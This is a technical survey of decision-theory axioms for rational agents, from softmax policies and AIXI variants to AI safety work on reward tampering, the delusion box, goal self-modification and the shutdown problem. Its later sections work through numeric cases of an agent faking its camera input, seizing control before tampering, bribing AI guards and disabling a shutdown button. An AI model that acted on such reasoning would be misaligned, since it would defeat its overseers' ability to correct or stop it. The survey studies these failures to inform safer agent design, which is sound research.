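1. *The policy.* By Policy IIA, the ratio between two probabilities is some function ψ of the difference in value. Comparing a with b and then b with c must give the same result as comparing a with c directly, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which give the softmax policy.
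2. *The bonus.* By Value IIA, losing an action of probability p costs some amount f(p). With two actions, removing either one gives a formula for the same total value, so f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)). With three actions, the total must be the same whichever action joins the list last. Together these conditions imply f(p) = −(1/β) ln(1 − p). Adding up the contributions of all the actions then gives the formula for V(s).
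3. *The future.* Substituting this V into the relation between actions and next states gives the equation for Q.

Pitis calls Value IIA "a strong assumption" because much of the derivation relies on it, especially the second step. It rules out even plain averaging. If an agent averages over n equally good actions, removing one leaves the value unchanged but raises the probability of each remaining action from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). Under Value IIA, duplicate actions add value instead. With β = 1, ten identical buttons that each lead to a value of 0 are together worth ln 10, or about 2.3.

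Duplicates also distort the policy. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase one another. The softmax policy picks one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time. One remedy is to group similar actions and choose a group first, but this gives up Policy IIA across groups.

Randomising is a defect in an agent that wants only reward. Pitis proves that, with discount factors below 1, the reward the agent actually earns never falls as β rises, so it does best by approaching the deterministic policy. Discount factors above 1 can cause worse problems. In one of his examples, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always taking the safe action is best and has a value of 20, but if β is below about 0.38, the equations for a softmax agent have no finite solution.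 An additional axiom, under which the far future eventually stops mattering, excludes such cases.

Pitis argues that being able to choose has a value of its own, since an agent, unlike an imposed lottery, can adapt to what it learns. A softmax policy also lets a designer add or remove actions without changing the agent's relative preferences among the rest. He regards the bonus as a design decision and admits that he assumes the value of choosing in his axioms.

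This seems a legitimate goal if the designer really wants the agent to keep its options open. But entropy is a crude measure of the value of adapting, because it depends only on the action probabilities. The agent gets the same bonus whether it has much left to learn or nothing.

### Preferences that depend on the past

Without memorylessness, the same future can be better or worse depending on what came before. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies people whose patience and attitude to risk change with experience. Haskell assumes a fixed number of periods and preferences over combinations of a past history and a plan for the future. These preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent. Haskell does not assume independence, but does assume some further conditions, such as that more consumption now is better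 if it leaves all later utilities unchanged.

Haskell proves that one can then calculate the utility of a plan one period at a time:

U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, U′))

Here h is the history, c is current consumption, and U′ lists the utility of the rest of the plan for each possible next state. M reduces this list to a single number, the certain utility that would be just as good, and W combines that number with c. Discounted expected utility is the special case in which M is the expected value and W adds a discounted M to the utility of c.

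This formula alone doesn't make planning easier, because W and M can depend on the whole history. Haskell therefore groups two histories together if they end in the same physical state, if every future plan is equally good after either one, and if they stay equivalent after any identical next step. He proves that the formula still works if h records only the group. Any other summary that supports such a formula must make at least the same distinctions, so no coarser grouping would work.

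Habits are a simple example. Suppose a person enjoys consumption only relative to a habit level z, which moves halfway towards what they consume each period. Starting from z = 4, consuming 2 and then 6 takes z to 3 and then 4.5. Consuming 5 and then 4.5 also ends at z = 4.5. The person's preferences from then on are the same after either history, so the single number z can replace the history.

The usual method of planning backwards from the last period works on this larger state if the agent's options depend only on that state and the set of options is non-empty, closed and bounded, and changes continuously with the state. The resulting policy is at least as good as any policy that uses the full history. If the robot's options depend on its battery charge, the state has to include the charge even if the owner doesn't care about it.

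Haskell's theorem doesn't guarantee that the expanded state is small. If an owner has two cleaning methods and wants each of ten rooms cleaned by a different method from last time, the state must include the last method used in each room, a record with 1,024 possible values. More complicated wishes may require recording the entire history.

An agent's choices may also fail to show how the past affects it. In another of Haskell's examples, a person becomes more anxious after disasters. The anxiety makes further disasters seem more likely, and it is unpleasant in itself. An observer may be unable to separate these two effects from the person's choices, just as an observer cannot tell from a robot's bets on the gate whether they reflect its beliefs or rewards that are worth more in one state than in another.

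A goal can legitimately depend on the past, because what happened earlier can be part of what someone wants, as with the owner who wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped. An agent influenced by the past is sometimes letting sunk costs affect its decisions, but Haskell's agents are dynamically consistent, so they follow their own plans. The main drawback of depending on the past is that the agent has more to remember and more states to plan for.

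However, rewards that depend on memory cannot express every unusual goal. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals and identified five that can each express a task the other four cannot: rewards with a bonus such as entropy, nonlinear functions of the total reward, rewards that depend on a small memory, formulas in temporal logic, and long-run average reward.

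## Utilities over whole histories and the chance of death

An owner whose goal is hard to express as rewards can instead give the agent a utility for every history. Wyeth and Hutter built a version of AIXI that accepts any such utility function u, within certain limits. It keeps AIXI's mixture ξ of computable environments but chooses the policy π with the highest value of

V(π, ξ) = E[u(h)]

where h is the whole history, possibly endless, that results when π acts in ξ. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which u(h) is the discounted sum of the rewards in h. The owner who wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped can state this goal directly, without looking for a Markov reward.

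They are partly motivated by safety, because they think a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. Mennen (2012) similarly objects in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* that AIXI can optimise only its input, so it would tamper with its input channel to observe good things instead of making them happen. Utilities over histories don't remove this problem, because a history contains only actions and observations. A robot whose utility depends on its camera showing a clean floor can hold a photograph of one in front of the lens. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that he doesn't expect a safe but useful utility function to be easy to write down.

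### When waiting is always better

Some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter's example is like the earlier environment in which the reward for stopping keeps growing, but without discounting. The agent can press a button once, earning 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t and nothing if it never presses. Pressing one step later would always earn more. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes an older version by the philosopher John Pollock, who asked in 1983 when to drink a wine that improves forever.

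Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which means that along any endless history, the gap in utility between the best and worst continuations after n steps shrinks to zero as n grows. In the example, the gap doesn't shrink, because an agent that has waited for n steps may still end up with 0 or with almost 1, however large n is. Discounting makes it shrink, since with γ = 0.9, whatever the agent can still earn after n steps of waiting is worth at most 0.9ⁿ.

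If u is continuous, a best policy exists. The argument resembles one that Lattimore and Hutter gave for discounted rewards:

1. Take a series of policies whose values approach the highest value that any policy can approach.
2. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Of those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at the second step after every possible observation, and so on.
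3. The choices they agree on define a limiting policy. By continuity, its value is the limit of their values, so no policy is better.

In the button example, the limiting policy is to wait forever. The values of the other policies approach 1, but the value of this one is 0.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist, and it excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose the owner wants the robot to mop the hall over and over forever. Whether it will do so can't be determined from any finite number of steps, so this utility isn't continuous. Yet a robot that always mops is optimal. The long-run average of rewards isn't continuous either.

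The utility u need not be continuous even if a program can approximate it from below, although Wyeth and Hutter state that it must be. In their own example, a program can report 0 until it sees the agent press the button and then report 1 − 1/t, where t is the time of the press, yet this utility is discontinuous. For such utilities, the policies' values have a least upper bound, but there may be no policy that reaches it.

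### Two kinds of continuity

The continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern (vNM) concerns small changes in probability, while Wyeth and Hutter's condition concerns events in the distant future. The agent with the button satisfies the vNM axiom. For example, it is indifferent between pressing at step 2 and a lottery with a 5/9 chance of pressing at step 10 and a 4/9 chance of never pressing, since 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5. It also satisfies the other three vNM axioms, because it ranks lotteries by expected utility, but it still has no best policy.

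Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, points out that the vNM theorem needs no notion of closeness between outcomes. A bounded and continuous utility requires a stronger continuity axiom that preserves preferences in the limit. If every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as Q, and the sequence approaches P, then P is at least as good as Q. The agent with the button violates this axiom. For every n ≥ 2, pressing at step n is at least as good as pressing at step 2, but as n grows these histories approach the one in which the agent never presses, which is worse than pressing at step 2.

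Pitis likewise has a separate axiom, "horizon continuity", about policies that follow one plan for n steps and then switch to another. He uses it to prove that if an optimal policy exists, there is one that depends only on the current state.

An agent can also have a best policy without vNM continuity. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences over histories with a fixed final step. In one of their examples, the agent puts avoiding an unacceptable event above everything else, as in Safety First, but considers expected utility only when the event has no chance of happening. These preferences violate both continuity and independence, so no reward function expresses them. They still satisfy a weaker form of independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others may turn a strict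 preference into indifference, but never reverses it. Planning backwards from the last step therefore still works, because improving what happens after each observation never makes the whole plan worse.

### Why AIXI's probabilities fall short of one

AIXI's mixture contains every program that could produce the agent's observations, including programs that print a few observations and then nothing more. Suppose three programs fit the history so far, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first predicts dust, the second predicts no dust, and the third never prints another symbol. The agent gives dust a probability of 50% and no dust 30%, and assigns the remaining 20% to neither.

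Mathematicians call a belief of this kind a semimeasure. The missing part after a history h is the semimeasure loss,

L(h) = ν(h) − Σ ν(he)

where the sum runs over every observation and reward e that could come next.

Removing the silent programs from the list would solve the problem, but no algorithm can identify them all. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something later. Leike and Hutter report that the mixture without these programs is not even limit-computable. An easier remedy is Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the predictions at each step to add up to 1. In the example, dust then has a probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Wyeth and Hutter doubt there is any canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

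### The missing probability as a chance of death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying. An agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so an agent that receives no observation can never act again.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this reading is mathematically sound. Every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which L(h) is the probability that the history stops at h. The utility function must then be defined on both kinds of history.

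The obvious utility for a finite history is the discounted sum of the rewards received before it ended. AIXI's original definition instead counts only rewards in histories that never end. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. The newer "recursive" definition counts every reward the agent receives, so an agent using it chooses the first.

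Martin and colleagues proved that, under the newer definition, the end of a history has exactly the same value as a permanent state with a reward of 0, and the designer doesn't have to program this value into the agent.

### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program might describe the robot's destruction and keep printing a black camera image forever, and another might stop printing when nothing has happened to the robot. They suggest that stopping means only that the program has no further predictions.

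On this reading, the agent's belief is a credal set, the set of all probability distributions p that give each event A at least its probability under the semimeasure ν, so p(A) ≥ ν(A). The missing 0.2 can go to dust, to no dust, or be split between them, so the probability of dust can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

The agent still needs a single value for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a utility f that is never negative is

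∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

For ordinary probabilities, the integral equals the expected value. Suppose instead that some probability is missing, and that dust leads to a utility of 10 and no dust to 4. The utility is certain to be at least 4, and the agent gives probability 0.5 to dust, which would add 6. The integral is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7. This equals 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4, the expected utility if all the missing probability goes to the worse outcome.

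The same is true in general. If a program stops producing output after h, its weight counts towards the event f ≥ b only if every continuation of h has a utility of at least b. The integral therefore gives that weight the utility of the worst continuation. This makes the integral equal to the lowest expected utility over the credal set, as in the maxmin rule for pessimistic agents.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is zero reward forever. The Choquet integral of the discounted sum of rewards then equals the recursive value, so an agent acts the same whether it treats silence as death or as ignorance.

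### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which 0 is not a possible reward. At each step, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the agent receives it. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ, so always taking the safe action has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes the risky action receives its tth reward with probability 1/2ᵗ. If the end of the history adds no value, this policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and the agent should take the safe action.

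Under the Choquet integral, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, because no lower reward is possible. If the environment falls silent after k rewards, the agent has already collected 2 − 2/2ᵏ, and the worst continuation adds 1/2ᵏ. Averaging over k gives 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. Other treatments of the missing probability give different values again:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of the risky policy | Better policy |
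|---|---|---|
| Only endless histories count (AIXI's original definition) | 0 | safe |
| The history ends, and the agent keeps what it earned | 2/3 | safe |
| The worst possible continuation follows | 4/3 | risky |
| Normalisation, as if silence could not happen | 2 | risky |

If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, the third value falls to 2/3 and the pessimistic agent switches to the safe policy, even if no environment it considers likely ever gives a reward of 0.

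Wyeth and Hutter favour the ignorance reading partly because it is easier to compute. If a program can approximate u from below, another program can approximate the Choquet value from below. A silent program initially counts as leading to the worst continuation, so later output can only raise the estimate. Under the death reading, where death is worth 0, new output can also lower the estimate if some rewards are negative. Being easier to compute doesn't show that pessimism is correct, and Wyeth and Hutter say that reading the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

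### Adding a constant to every reward

Under the vNM axioms, adding a constant to every utility does not change an agent's preferences. But Martin and colleagues found that adding a constant to every reward can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. They proved this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action leads to a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to end the history. If all rewards are negative and an action certain to end the history is available, the agent takes such an action immediately.

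Suppose we subtract 1 from each of the cleaning robot's rewards and the history ends when the robot falls. Sweeping the middle of the room then earns −0.5 per step, a discounted total of −5 with γ = 0.9, while throwing itself down the stairs is worth 0.

In the perilous environment, the same shift is enough to change the decision when silence means death:

| Rewards (safe, risky) | Value of playing safe | Risky policy, silence as death | Risky policy, silence as ignorance |
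|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 7/3 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

An agent that treats silence as death chooses the safe action in the first two rows and the risky one in the last two, switching when the safe reward falls below 0.5. The vNM theorem still holds, because shifting the rewards changes the utility of a long history more than that of a short one. If death were an explicit state with its own reward, and we shifted that reward too, the decision would stay the same.

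The agent in the last column takes the risk in every row, with the same advantage of 1/3. It compares only endless histories, all of which contain the same number of rewards, so shifting the rewards adds the same constant to every utility. This seems to me a better argument for the ignorance reading than its computability, at least for a designer who doesn't intend the zero point of the rewards to mean anything.

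The same problem arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when a task can end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses extra rewards based on differences in potential, which normally leave the best behaviour unchanged. The potential must be zero when an episode ends, so adding a constant to it everywhere else changes the agent's incentive to finish.

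Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a "tripwire", because an agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous. The tripwire also depends on the agent believing that its destruction would end the history. If it instead expects destruction to be followed by a black image and a reward of −1 at every step, it has no reason to destroy itself.

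### Survival as evidence of safety

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate how likely it is to die, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that the history has a 10% chance of ending at each step in the first and never ends in the second. Every step the robot survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. The probability of the dangerous environment falls to about 11% after 20 steps and about 1% after 44.

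Martin and colleagues proved that the odds AIXI assigns to a risky environment against its safe counterpart never rise. They also proved that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step approaches zero, even if the true risk stays the same. The second result is best read as describing an agent that happens to survive, since at a constant risk of 10% per step, fewer than one agent in 30,000 lasts 100 steps. The survivors become confident that they were never in danger, even though each update follows Bayes' rule.

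The estimate concerns only the actions AIXI takes. In the paper's words, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, if one action is always safe and another is to jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against its belief that jumping is fatal.

### Choices that the axioms leave open

The vNM axioms allow an agent to treat the end of a history as either death or ignorance about what follows. An agent that treats it as death maximises expected utility over finite and infinite histories. An agent that uses the Choquet integral does too, but it gives each finite history the utility of its worst continuation. This second agent is a maxmin agent, and although maxmin agents with other credal sets can violate independence, this one doesn't. The two agents have the same beliefs and obey the same axioms, and differ only in the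 utility they assign to histories that end.

The axioms require the owner to compare stopping with continuing, because completeness covers lotteries over finite histories too. Suppose she is indifferent between a robot that stops for good today and one that continues forever with a reward of 0.2 per step. If an end to the robot's percepts means death, the designer can represent this preference by subtracting 0.2 from every reward. If the designer never asks her, the robot will treat its own end as equal to a reward of 0, wherever 0 happens to fall on her scale. Bowling and colleagues' theorem avoids this for an owner who ranks histories of different lengths, because it gives a reward of zero to any step that is exactly as good as no step.

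The designer can't tell from her preferences whether a program that stops producing output is predicting the robot's death, and the amount of missing probability depends on the reference machine. Suppose a program with a weight of 99% stops producing output as soon as the robot leaves the middle of the room. If missing output counts as death, with a value of 0, the robot stays in the middle, just as it does under a dogmatic prior. With normalisation, the robot ignores that program once it stops, and leaves if the other programs predict a higher reward elsewhere. Normalisation doesn't help if the program prints a reward of zero forever instead of stopping.

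## Consequences for safety

Writers on AI safety have argued that a capable rational agent would seize control of its own rewards, protect its goals from change and resist shutdown. Besides rationality, each argument depends on premises about what the agent wants, what it considers possible or what it can do, and the axioms don't settle any of these. This matters because no choice of prior or goal could prevent these behaviours if they followed from rationality alone.

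### The box and the camera

The most detailed argument about rewards is in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They begin by assuming that we can measure what we want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.

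Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. Under the "distal" hypothesis, the reward is the number on the box. Under the "proximal" hypothesis, it is the number the camera sees. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes testing them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The agent's reward then matches the number on the paper. This refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

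Cohen goes through the six premises of the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The last column gives cases in which each premise can fail, some of them his own:

| Premise | Subject | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Ability | A program with one narrow, fixed skill |
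| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Rationality | An agent designed to plan differently |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis | Prior | A chess program |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little | Environment and patience | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| 5. With enough possible actions, gaining lasting control of the reward is possible | Available actions | A program that can only move chess pieces |
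| 6. A much more capable agent beats less capable opponents | Ability | An agent no more capable than its overseers |

Only the second premise concerns rationality, and the axioms support it for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Reinforcement learning adds a further premise, that the agent values the reward it receives, whatever its designer meant the reward to measure.

### When tampering pays

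A version with the cleaning robot shows how much depends on the prior and on patience. Suppose honest cleaning earns 0.5 per step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, holding up a sheet of paper earns 1 per step from then on. If the distal hypothesis is true, the robot loses one step's reward and goes back to cleaning. Write q for the robot's weight on the proximal hypothesis. If nobody interferes, the test is worth making when

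q > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ)

With γ = 0.5 the weight must be above a third, with γ = 0.9 above 9%, and with γ = 0.99 above 1%.

Cohen expects a chess program to fail this condition. "I get reward when I win" is a short hypothesis, while the rival proximal hypothesis has to include a description of a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. If the longer description needs 30 extra bits, its weight is about a billionth of the shorter one's, and the program would have to look about a billion steps ahead for testing it to be worthwhile. An agent that works in the physical world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis needs few extra bits.

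Designers might try to teach the agent that tampered rewards don't count by holding up paper themselves during training and pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis then needs only a small addition, "unless someone presses the button". He thinks enough such complications might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to look into this.

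Tampering alone doesn't endanger anyone except by leaving the floor dirty. The catastrophic conclusion comes from the last two premises. According to The Conversation, the agent would never stop raising the probability that its camera keeps seeing a 1, and would compete with people for every joule of usable energy. This again depends on patience. Suppose people notice open tampering and have a 10% chance of switching the robot off after each step. The robot could instead spend ten steps without reward gaining enough control that nobody can stop it:

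| Plan | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean honestly | 5 | 50 |
| Tamper openly | 5.26 | 9.17 |
| Take control first, then tamper | 3.49 | 90.4 |

Both robots satisfy the same axioms, but the less patient one tampers openly and soon gets caught. The more patient one tries to take control if its chance of success is above about 55% (counting failure as worth nothing) and otherwise cleans. This fits Cohen's remark that an agent unable to take over has good reason to avoid anything that looks bad.

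Cohen thinks using other AI systems as guards doesn't solve the problem, because a more advanced agent could offer them maximal reward forever and they would have no reason to refuse. He assumes that the guards are reward maximisers too, so his argument depends on the same premise about goals.

### Whether trained agents want reward

The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Training uses reward to select and adjust policies, but the resulting policy need not aim at reward or even represent it. Similarly, people can know that a drug would be more rewarding than anything in their lives and still refuse it.

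Cohen answers with the example of an agent that faces a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out the goal of each game, and it can do this only by treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for. He also doubts that any agent could maximise reward far better than people do unless it was trying to.

Cohen's answer shows that a competent agent must learn from the score. It doesn't show that the agent would be satisfied with a score it had faked, because a player can use the score as a guide to playing well without wanting to alter the display. Cohen considers "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" to be two descriptions of the same agent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise, which concerns how training leads an agent to interpret past rewards, and no axiom of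 rationality addresses that. The objection doesn't affect AIXI, which maximises received reward by definition.

### The delusion box

Eleven years before the argument about the camera, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examined agents that can alter their own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent. At every step, the agent supplies a small program that the box uses to transform the observation before the agent receives it.

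They compare four universal agents that plan in the same way and differ only in their utilities and in how they weight the future:

| Agent | What it wants | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High rewards | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, as soon as possible | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
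| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many environments | No |

Let P be the reward-seeking agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward above P. Not using it gives less than Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent could earn the maximum reward of 1 in every environment without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 0.5.

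The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Reaching its goal after n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can produce a convincing sequence of observations in three, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is about 0.8%.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the rest of the world from outputs it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue that it does not use the box constantly if it already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems because some lack full proofs.

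All four agents maximise an expected sum of utilities, so giving up the axioms would be an odd response to the delusion box. They behave differently because three of them value something they can produce at their own inputs, while the fourth values information that only the rest of the world can supply.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's program. In a simple case, the only possible replacement is a program that does nothing and gets a reward of 0, and the box can fake rewards without hiding other information. The reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own code, because the box gives it a reward of 1 for as long as its code stays the same. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the real environment, so they may first look for a safe place to do it.

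### Utilities about the world

Bill Hibbard proposed "model-based utility functions" as a remedy for wireheading, in which an agent directly stimulates its own reward. The agent first learns a model of the environment and then calculates utility from the state of the modelled world. Because the agent's history includes its own actions, the calculation can take tampering into account. When a cleaning robot's camera shows a clean floor, the model may give a 95% chance that the floor is clean if the robot has just swept thoroughly, but only 10% if it has held a photograph in front of the lens, so a robot whose utility depends on the floor being clean prefers to sweep.

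The remedy depends on the model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This argument is fair for gross errors but less convincing for small ones. A capable agent searches for whatever its model rates most highly, so it may find the few situations in which the model wrongly represents the floor as clean. The designer also has to identify what represents "clean floor" in a model that the agent learned itself.

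A designer may later want to replace an agent's utility function, but an agent that can affect its own program may have preferences about the replacement.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), examined universal agents that can change their own policies or utility functions. They found that the result depends on how the agent defines value. They compare three definitions:

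- *Hedonistic* value scores each future step by the utility function the agent will have at that step.
- *Ignorant* value scores the future by the current utility function, and assumes that the agent will keep acting on it whatever changes it makes.
- *Realistic* value also uses the current utility function, but predicts what the modified agent would actually do.

Suppose the cleaning robot can replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. Its modified self would have no reason to move, so it would stop cleaning. With γ = 0.9 and 0.5 per step for cleaning, the three definitions give these values:

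| Definition of value | Keep the present goal | Adopt the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot adopts the new goal. The ignorant robot sees no difference, so it may change its goal by accident. The realistic robot keeps its goal. Everitt, Filan and their colleagues proved that realistic agents modify themselves only in ways that leave their behaviour optimal under their original utility function. They assume that a modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

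The vNM axioms allow all three agents. If a history records the agent's utility function at each step, a hedonistic agent has an unusual utility over such histories. The ignorant agent has a false belief about its own future behaviour, and the axioms don't require true beliefs. The familiar claim that rational agents preserve their goals therefore needs the added assumptions that the agent judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts its modified self.

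The safety result also requires near-perfect planning. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2021) showed that it fails for agents that make mistakes. An imperfect agent may adopt a slightly worse version of itself, which is then more likely to choose another bad modification, and its performance can deteriorate exponentially.

Designers would welcome a realistic agent's stability if they had chosen the right goal, but the agent would have a reason to stop them from correcting a wrong one.

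### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied the simplest such correction, a shutdown button, in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that does its job, shuts down when someone presses the button, and neither prevents nor causes the press.

Suppose that carrying on is worth 5 to the cleaning robot, that its owner will press the button with probability 0.3, and that disabling the button costs 0.1. The designer can choose how much utility the robot gets from shutting down:

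| Utility of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it | Best for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 0 | Disable it |
| 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 5 | Leave it alone or press it |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 8 | Press it |

Only an exact match removes the motive to interfere, and the match doesn't last. If the robot finds a dustier room, which raises the value of carrying on to 6, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7, while disabling it is worth 5.9.

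Armstrong's method of "utility indifference" keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction to the utility of shutdown, recalculated for each action. Let N(a) be the expected utility after action a if nobody presses the button. With the correction, shutdown after a is also worth N(a), so

value of a = 0.7 × N(a) + 0.3 × N(a) = N(a)

The robot now has no reason to give up anything to disable the button. But the 0.3 probability of a press no longer affects its decision, so it plans as if nobody would ever press the button. It won't give up anything to keep the button working, and it will cut the wire if this gives it 0.01 more dust. It also has no reason to put a shutdown button in any helper robot it builds.

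*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) studies a wider family of such corrections. It proves that, under one of them, an agent maximises the new reward if the switch is certain to happen whatever the agent does, and the old reward if the switch is certain not to happen. The difficult cases are those where the agent can influence the event that triggers the switch.

In practice, the training method also matters. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examined environments in which a person or another system can override an agent's action. They found that some standard learning algorithms ignore the possibility of an override, while others learn to avoid overrides that would lower their reward. Like the ignorant agent, an agent that ignores overrides fails to take control into account, so it doesn't resist it. That may be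 useful in a simple learning program, but a designer can't rely on it in an agent that models its overseers well.

The conflict arises whenever shutdown and continued operation have different utilities and the agent can influence which occurs, even if the agent does not value its own survival. Ranking obedience above everything else, as in lexicographic preferences, creates a different problem, because the agent might put all its effort into making sure it never misses an instruction.

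### Giving up completeness

Elliott Thornley proposes changing the axioms instead of adjusting the agent's utilities. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves that agents meeting some weak-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Completeness is one of the conditions he suggests dropping.

A small change to either outcome can turn indifference into a preference. Suppose a robot is indifferent between a short day, when it collects 8 units of dust and is then shut down, and a long day, when it collects 15. It prefers a long day with 15 units to one with 14. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it must then prefer the short day to the long day with 14 units, which gives it a motive to bring about its own shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have no preference between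 the short day and either long day.

Thornley proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a history. A POST robot prefers more dust to less on days of equal length and has no preference between days of different lengths.

This alone doesn't stop the robot from disabling the button, because an agent without a preference between two options may choose either. Thornley therefore adds the principle that an agent with no preference between two results won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. If disabling the button means giving up a unit of dust, the robot won't disable it. The principle doesn't cover interference that requires no sacrifice or is even useful. Thornley replies that resisting shutdown will nearly always take at least some time or energy.

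*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. An agent following this rule maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. It might always treat short and long days as equally likely and compare only the average amount of dust on each.

This rule violates independence as well as completeness. Gamble A is an even chance of 8 units on a short day or 15 on a long day, and gamble B is an even chance of 9 on a short day or 13 on a long day. A robot that weights both lengths equally values A at 11.5 and B at 11, so it prefers A. If each gamble is mixed with an equal chance of a long day with 15 units, A is still worth 11.5, but the long days in B now average 14.33 units, so B is worth about 11.67 and the robot prefers B. The preference reverses entirely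 because the rule ignores how likely each length is, which is also why the robot doesn't care about the button.

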